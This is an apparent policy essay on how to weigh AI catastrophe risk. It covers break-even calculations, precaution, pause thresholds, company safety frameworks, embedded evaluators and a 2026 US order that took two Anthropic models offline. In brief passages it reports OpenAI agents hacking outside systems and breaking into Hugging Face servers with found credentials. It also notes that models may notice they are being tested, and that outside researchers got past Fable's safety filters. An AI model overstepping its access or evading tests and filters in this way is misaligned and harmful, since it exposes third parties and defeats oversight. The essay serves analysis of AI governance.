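Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can forecast the year 2100. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's test scores had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium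 Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but readers who expect rapid progress should use the panel's higher figures.

Some of the most useful forecasts depend on a condition that researchers can test, unlike a bare estimate of the chance of doom. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, which researchers can test for.

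### Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's guess

Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, which is much higher than the panel's figures. But he rated the risk from existing models as low, as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported, so his estimate does not support recalling any of them.

Other people's estimates vary even more widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, Axios reported, while Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton recently said between 10 and 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". In an earlier interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he also guessed 10 to 20 percent. He said nearly all experts could agree that the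 chance of an AI takeover was very likely above 1 percent and below 99 percent.

A wild guess at the probability of catastrophe can be good enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. One way to check is to calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify drastic action.

### A break-even calculation

An intervention is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

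Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the intervention, *r* is the share of that chance the intervention removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* is the cost of intervening. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the intervention $200 billion. These figures are illustrative, though US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths.

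| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Chance of catastrophe needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over 200%, which is impossible |
| 5% | Over 40% |
| 10% | Over 20% |
| 50% | Over 4% |

The share of the risk that an intervention removes matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. Someone who put the danger at only 5 percent should support a pause that removed half the risk, while someone who put it at 15 percent should oppose one that removed a tenth. Recalling one model might remove almost none of the risk if people could switch to an equally capable rival. If a pause let a less careful country take the lead, it could increase the risk, making *r* negative, and then no probability would justify it.

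The size of the loss matters just as much. A $100 billion cyberattack also meets the definition of a catastrophe, but spending $200 billion to prevent one would cost more than it saved, even if the attack were certain. The Delphi estimates combine the two kinds of catastrophe, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

They do give a rough idea of *r* for ordinary measures. The experts thought pragmatic steps would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 44 percent, from 21.5 to 12 percent. If governments are going to take such steps anyway, advocates of a pause should count only the risk that would remain. If that risk is 12 percent, the $200 billion intervention is worthwhile if it removes half of it but not if it removes a tenth.

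There is much less evidence about *r* than about *p*. For a pause, *r* depends mainly on how much safety researchers achieve with the extra time. The economist Gan pointed out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan built a model around the AI Futures Project's assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development went ahead at full speed. The model also includes two promises a regulator might make, to keep the risk below about 1 percent a month and to delay development by no more than a year.

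In one plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development at the original pace while continuing the safety work. If the research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, which would make *r* about 89 percent. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, no plan would let the company keep both promises.

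Delay is also risky. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger of training a stronger model, but the models already in use can still cause harm.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) started from what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. He concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. For comparison, he noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

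One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, so the illustrative $200 billion is not an absurd sum. But Jones's conclusion also depends on how effectively the money reduces risk. The conclusion supports spending more on safety, which is different from giving up the benefits of faster AI development.

### Where the calculation fails

Extinction would kill so many people that even a small change in its probability greatly changes the expected number of deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

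At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, more than 600 years of the world's present economic output. A $200 billion intervention that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 40,000. The skeptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent is nearly 50 times that. But the same formula could justify almost any proposal that reduced the risk slightly, including proposals that contradict each other. Someone who believed that an American lead made extinction 0.1 percentage points less likely could use it to justify spending almost any amount to race China.

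The results also depend heavily on values that no study of AI can settle. In a presentation, Jones (2025) asked what risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes them much richer. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra wealth, the answer was 33 percent. It fell to 2 percent or less under the assumption that extra wealth matters less to people who are already comfortable. It rose back to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates, because people would then be trading one risk of dying for another.

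Some catastrophes may be missing from the calculation. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined. It proposes having one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

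Detailed scenarios can calm people as well as alarm them, since a vague fear may seem less likely to come true once someone has to explain each step. But the insurers would still be guessing about events with no record. The break-even calculation is better used to find which guess a decision depends on than as a measurement.

### Precaution, and what it forbids

Advocates of urgent intervention can invoke the precautionary principle to argue that unreliable risk estimates are themselves a reason for caution. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For AI, a strict version of the principle would require developers to show that a system is safe before they build it.

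The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict rule against taking unproven risks forbids everything, because action and inaction both carry risks. A pause in AI development could delay medical treatments, let a more reckless country get ahead and prolong people's exposure to the flaws of existing models. The rule would therefore forbid both the pause and continued development.

A narrower version of the principle, which is to prefer mistakes that can be corrected, avoids much of this problem. How much precaution it justifies depends on the kind of catastrophe. It is a good argument for delaying superintelligence, because a government can end a pause but nobody can reverse extinction, although a pause also does some permanent harm when patients die waiting for a treatment. It is a much weaker argument for recalling a current model over the danger of cyberattacks, since a country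 can recover from even a very expensive attack.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an evidence dilemma in which governments risk acting too early or too late. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much a government would learn by waiting and how much less useful the intervention would become.

Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that a $200 billion intervention would remove half the risk. Acting now prevents an expected loss of $500 billion, for an expected net gain of $300 billion. Suppose also that a one-year study would show for certain whether the danger was real. If the intervention would still work as well after the study, waiting would be better, because the government would have only a 10 percent chance of needing to spend the $200 billion. The expected net gain would then be $480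 billion.

But the intervention might work less well after a year's delay. In this example, waiting is better only if the intervention would still remove at least 32 percent of the risk. If it would remove only 10 percent, the expected gain from waiting falls to $80 billion, and acting at once would be better.

Studies rarely settle a question completely. Geoffrey Irving expects the main disputes to remain open until it is too late to act, and if he is right, waiting for more evidence has little value. But researchers could answer some questions within months, such as whether current models help trained biologists make a virus, and a short delay may be sensible for those. Evidence about how a superintelligence would behave is much harder to get without building one.

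### Whether governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI examines how delay could make an intervention less effective. He asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today could still do so later. He considers a ban on training runs above a certain size, which inspectors would enforce by monitoring the data centers that contain most AI chips.

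This is feasible now because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide. Barnett described 15 developments that could make it much harder, and judged five of them almost impossible to reverse. They fall into four groups:

- **Chips spread.** Smuggling and ordinary sales could put too many chips in places that governments can't monitor.
- **Training gets easier.** Better methods could let developers use fewer chips, or split the work among many small sites.
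- **Someone builds a dangerous model.** Running a finished model takes only a few chips, and no known method can prove to a rival country that its developer has deleted every copy.
- **Politics changes.** People may come to depend on AI, companies may gain more influence, or the US and China may become too hostile to allow inspections.

Estimates of how much better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Chips are also getting faster.

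An international agreement might also become harder to sustain over time because rivals would have much less time to respond if a country broke it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power keeps growing. At the start, a trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both had kept to the pause for two years, it would need less than six.

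Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody will be able to see the point of no return before passing it. This argument has the same weakness as strict precaution. Someone could have made it in 2023 and could make it again in 2035, so it can't establish that this is the right year to act. Barnett also works for an organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and he asserts that his proposals would cost little but doesn't estimate the cost.

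The proposals are much milder than a halt, though. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund monitoring technology, share some information with China, and require companies to report on their models' abilities. If these measures cost $2 billion and removed a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected benefit would cover the cost even if the chance of catastrophe were only 0.2 percent.

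Preserving the option of a halt would cost money. Discouraging sales of chips to small buyers would also leave a few large companies with more control over computing power, the kind of concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Even so, the argument for preserving the option is much stronger than the argument for halting now.

### The cost of a false alarm

A needless intervention can also make later warnings less credible. If a government acted whenever the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, nine times out of ten no catastrophe would have happened anyway. Each decision might have been correct, but most would look like mistakes to the public. Even a successful intervention might look like a mistake, because people can't see the disaster it prevented.

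A needless intervention could do more damage than its direct cost. Suppose one costs $200 billion and angers the public, so the chance that the government acts on its next serious warning falls from 80 to 60 percent. If that warning concerned a $10 trillion catastrophe with a 50 percent chance of happening, and spending another $200 billion would halve that chance, the expected cost of the lost credibility would be $460 billion.

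Advocates of a pause already face this problem to some extent. Companies ignored the 2023 open letter's call for a pause, and no catastrophe followed. The letter's supporters can reply that they were worried about where the technology was heading, but their opponents can still cite the letter as a false alarm.

This consideration counts most heavily against interventions that everyone notices, such as recalling a popular model on weak evidence. It hardly counts against Barnett's preparations, because a government can track chips without announcing an emergency. It also gives a government that does intervene a reason to explain what it has found and what evidence would make it reverse the decision.

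### Thresholds agreed in advance

People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may still agree on how to respond if a particular warning sign appears. A skeptic who expects AI to remain controllable could accept a rule that development must pause if agents copy themselves out of a company's computers, because they don't expect the rule to be triggered. Someone more worried gets a commitment to act before a disaster. Agreeing early also means fewer people know how much money the rule will cost them, and it protects the government's credibility, since the government can point to a standard it set before the alarm.

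The AI Futures Project has proposed a threshold for risk itself. Outside assessors would make sure that no company created more than, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe in any month. A company that used its full allowance every month would create an 11 percent chance over a year, and three such companies would together create a chance of about 30 percent.

The assessors would also need to measure the risk, which nobody knows how to do. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of 160, a company could be far above or far below the limit depending on which assessor it hired. Gan compared this limit with rules on how companies divide their computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Inspectors could check that division much more easily, but the danger would then depend on how productive the safety research turned out to be.

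Thresholds for ability fall between the two, since researchers can test whether a model can do something specific, such as break into a defended network. But the tests miss some important abilities, and Barnett notes that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. If a company learns that a model is dangerous after it has already built it, people may never be sure that every copy is gone.

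The threshold therefore has to be well below the level that people fear. Suppose models became dangerous when they could complete tasks of a certain length, and a restriction took a year to bring into force. By METR's latest estimate, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so the restriction would have to start when models could handle tasks only a tenth as long. Those models would probably be safe and useful, so critics would see the restriction as needless, and its supporters would have no disaster to point to.

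## Whether AI companies should decide for themselves

The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a restriction depends partly on who does the calculation. Suppose a restriction would cost an AI company $20 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. For the world, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.4 percent. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so if it considered only its owners' money, it would accept the restriction only above 4 percent. At 2 percent, the public could want the restriction and the company could oppose it, even if they agreed on every fact about the model.

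The size and spread of the danger therefore affect who should decide. A company that can harm only itself and its customers has good reason to be careful, and its customers can leave. The further the harm could spread, the more of it would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

### Five tests for a decision-maker

Ideally, whoever decides to train, release or withdraw a model would pass five tests:

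1. **Harm:** they would suffer if the decision turned out badly, or they represent the people who would.
2. **Information:** they know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
3. **Speed:** they can act before the harm occurs.
4. **Accountability:** the people affected can remove them or make them pay for a bad decision.
5. **Reach:** their decision binds every developer that could cause the same harm.

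No company, government or international body passes all five tests. Companies have the best information and can act fastest whatever the threat, but they do worse on the other tests the more widely the harm could spread.

| Kind of threat | Example | Who bears the harm | Best claim to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained harm | An agent deletes a customer's files | The company and its customers | The company, under ordinary law |
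| National security threat | A model helps attackers shut down a country's power grid | The people of that country | Its government |
| Global threat | An engineered disease spreads, or nobody can stop an AI system | Everyone | Governments acting together |

Reach matters little in the first row, because a company can fix its own faulty agent without help. It matters more than almost anything else in the last row, because if several companies could build the same dangerous system, a careful decision by one of them would not protect people for long.

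### Fear of AI and distrust of governments

The table doesn't show that governments would use their power well. Someone can expect a catastrophe and still not want any government to be able to halt AI development. Officials might use that power to punish a company whose politics they dislike, or to keep the strongest models for their own army and spies. They might also not use it at all. In September 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A person with these worries may prefer to leave decisions to several competing companies, none of which can impose its choice on the whole country.

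The opposite combination is just as consistent. Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he wants outsiders to restrain the companies because he distrusts their judgment. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about who should decide, because they differ on which institution would misuse the power less. The companies' conduct in 2026 provides some evidence about how they would use it.

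### The case for companies

Developers see a model before anyone else. They can watch it during training, read its reasoning and search the records of what it did. A regulator has to ask for this information and may not know what to ask for. Developers can also act within hours, because the model runs on computers they control. OpenAI's staff should now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. An agency that had to gather evidence and hear objections would need much longer.

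Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best example of a company using these advantages. Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so they could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic gave up sales to do this, and it did not wait for an attack to prove the danger. OpenAI later planned similar limits on Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

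Amodei hopes that companies will copy each other's precautions in this way, and calls the process a "Race to the Top". For example, he wrote in his November essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

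Mowshowitz objects that by racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race too, which cancels much of the benefit of their copying its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. Amodei gives this objection some support in his essay, where he concedes that a company can set an example without being in first place, though less effectively.

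### What Anthropic held back in November

On November 30 Amodei announced several new restraints. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights, the files anyone would need to copy and run it, and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

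Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, a median estimate that Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay that matters competitively can have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and when training begins, the company can use what it has discovered.

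The 14-day wait could achieve more if it applied throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Someone who thinks alignment needs years of work would still consider two weeks very little.

The training delay was mainly meant to secure and align one model, so its length is not the only measure of its value. If a thief would otherwise have stolen that model, six weeks of security work could be very valuable. But the delay is weak evidence that a company acting alone can give the world much more time. Pausing a general release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally, where it could help build its successor.

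### Money and competition

Anthropic announced these measures eleven days after its stock market debut, the largest on record, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It had also committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its revenue has to grow very quickly to cover these commitments, and better models are the most obvious way to achieve that.

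Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. A month later, Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". These positions are not strictly contradictory, because he uses "full" to mean that models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. But Anthropic still has a strong commercial reason to get as close to full recursive self-improvement as it can, and at present it decides for itself where the limit is.

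Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay shows that this reading was a little too pessimistic. Even so, the company has not come close to sacrificing its competitive position.

Leaders who did not care about money would still face the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that stopped alone would bear all the losses from stopping and remove little of the risk. They might continue because they thought their rivals would be less careful, which is the reason Jacob Coxon heard at Anthropic.

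OpenAI's record is worse. On the day its executives went to the White House to promise better controls, The New York Times reported that they had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed that report and noted that Altman was delaying OpenAI's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman evidently thinks outside shareholders could make such decisions harder. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want returns.

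### What the companies have promised in writing

Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, many developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In principle, companies could use these frameworks to answer the objection that they make decisions under commercial pressure, because they can decide in advance when they will stop.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

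These scores need careful reading because the graders compared a very young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. The graders also judged what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scores date from December 2025, before several revisions, including the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026.

One of their findings casts doubt on Amodei's Race to the Top. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices together would have earned 75 percent but the median was 20. Companies could have copied these practices from each other at once, without any scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 got no credit for involving internal auditors.

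The wording of the frameworks matters more than the totals. Most companies hedged drastic steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so they could all become more dangerous together without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation. A company that breaks its framework may now face a fine in California, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

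### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has made one much more specific promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to recognize when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. As Cotra (2026) summarized in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the two conditions are that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is a plausible cause.

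A figure as definite as "twice as fast" still left the company a lot of discretion. The sequence of its statements shows how:

- **August:** Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, which allowed that it might be more, the central estimate was just below 2, Brinsa reported, though Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low.
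- **Early November:** A securities filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 5:** METR published a review of the August report, which concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".
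- **November 10:** In an amended filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic's August statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, so the wording put nobody in immediate danger. But the threshold was supposed to give an early warning. The statement defeated much of that purpose by telling the public only that the company had not reached the threshold, when it might have been within a few hundredths of it.

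Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing that it had met the threshold nine days before its shares began trading. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, but Anthropic could probably have used vaguer words. The larger problem is that Anthropic defined the threshold, collected the data, chose how to describe the result and decided what to do about it. It continued its research after meeting the threshold.

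### What employees can do

Some people who work on safety inside AI companies have decided that objecting from within is not enough. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is more telling than an outsider's would be because he had been responsible for explaining the company's safety work to the public.

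On October 8 Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If they all did, the people who remained would be the ones least likely to notice a danger or object to it. An alignment researcher who stays may also be the reason a particular model is safe. But companies compete fiercely for researchers, and if Amodei is right that a few recruits can change what a company cares about, many departures might change it more. Bengio's advice makes the most sense for staff whose managers already ignore their objections.

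Employees can only try to persuade their companies, publicize their concerns or leave. Coxon and Robinson both drew attention to their companies' faults, but neither could stop a training run.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino described:

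1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

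The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord would fix real weaknesses if companies carry it out well. An internal team assigned to check that people respond to alerts might have caught the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June, more than three weeks before the company discovered what its agents were doing. The accord's call for internal checks and a board committee also addresses the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found.

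But the outside auditor only assesses the controls. The board committee is the highest authority in the scheme, and directors have duties to the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. No Chinese company signed the accord, and neither did Reflection, the American developer of the open-weight model Beam.

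### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders used to test a model mainly when it was finished, shortly before its release. That would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because almost all the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished product isn't enough:

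- The worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally.
- The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- Models may notice that people are testing them.

Apollo evaluates AI systems and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the July incident still supports the argument.

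Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as an evaluator on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also makes money by helping other organizations adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own business.

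In October Anthropic set out what evaluators need, including independence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is a large firm and may not need Anthropic's money, but the arrangement still seems to conflict with the spirit of that rule. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, though neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are also no agreed standards for what evaluators may see or how they must report it.

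METR is a more convincing choice. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment and with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms are much better than before. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

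METR's November assessment shows how much that exception can cover. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. The assessment was still far more useful than a risk report that only Anthropic had seen in full.

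### Who can say no?

An evaluator's main power is to publish. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic, which had expected to meet its threshold soon, announced that it had met it. The assessment may have contributed to this change, though Anthropic also had its own data and a share sale to prepare. Companies find it harder to describe their position favorably when credible outsiders have seen the same figures.

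But publication is too slow for an emergency. METR needed 11 weeks for its research, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers within a day of finding Hugging Face credentials. A company can also read a critical report, disagree with it and carry on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about development.

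A company could solve this by signing a contract that, for example, bars it from starting a large training run until its evaluators agree. That would give outsiders a real veto, but it would also give a few unelected people enormous power. Their evidence might be too weak to justify that power. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but its team would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. A company under pressure could also decline to renew such a contract, and its rivals would never have signed one.

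Neither the accord nor the evaluators' present terms gives anyone outside a company the power to stop it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much slowing down is necessary but supports him on this. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgments, but he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

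## The US order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, without a defined process and with a letter that gave no reasons. No other government action against a present-day system has come as close to a full recall. Amodei asked for a defined process in November.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was public and had filters that blocked most requests that looked like hacking, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would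 still be far from anything dangerous. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus, but Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past the filters, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused.

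At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a license to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. That meant almost everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

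Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. So the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on June 26 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next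 day. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. It was unclear what criteria the officials used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered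 release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

OpenAI complied but objected. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

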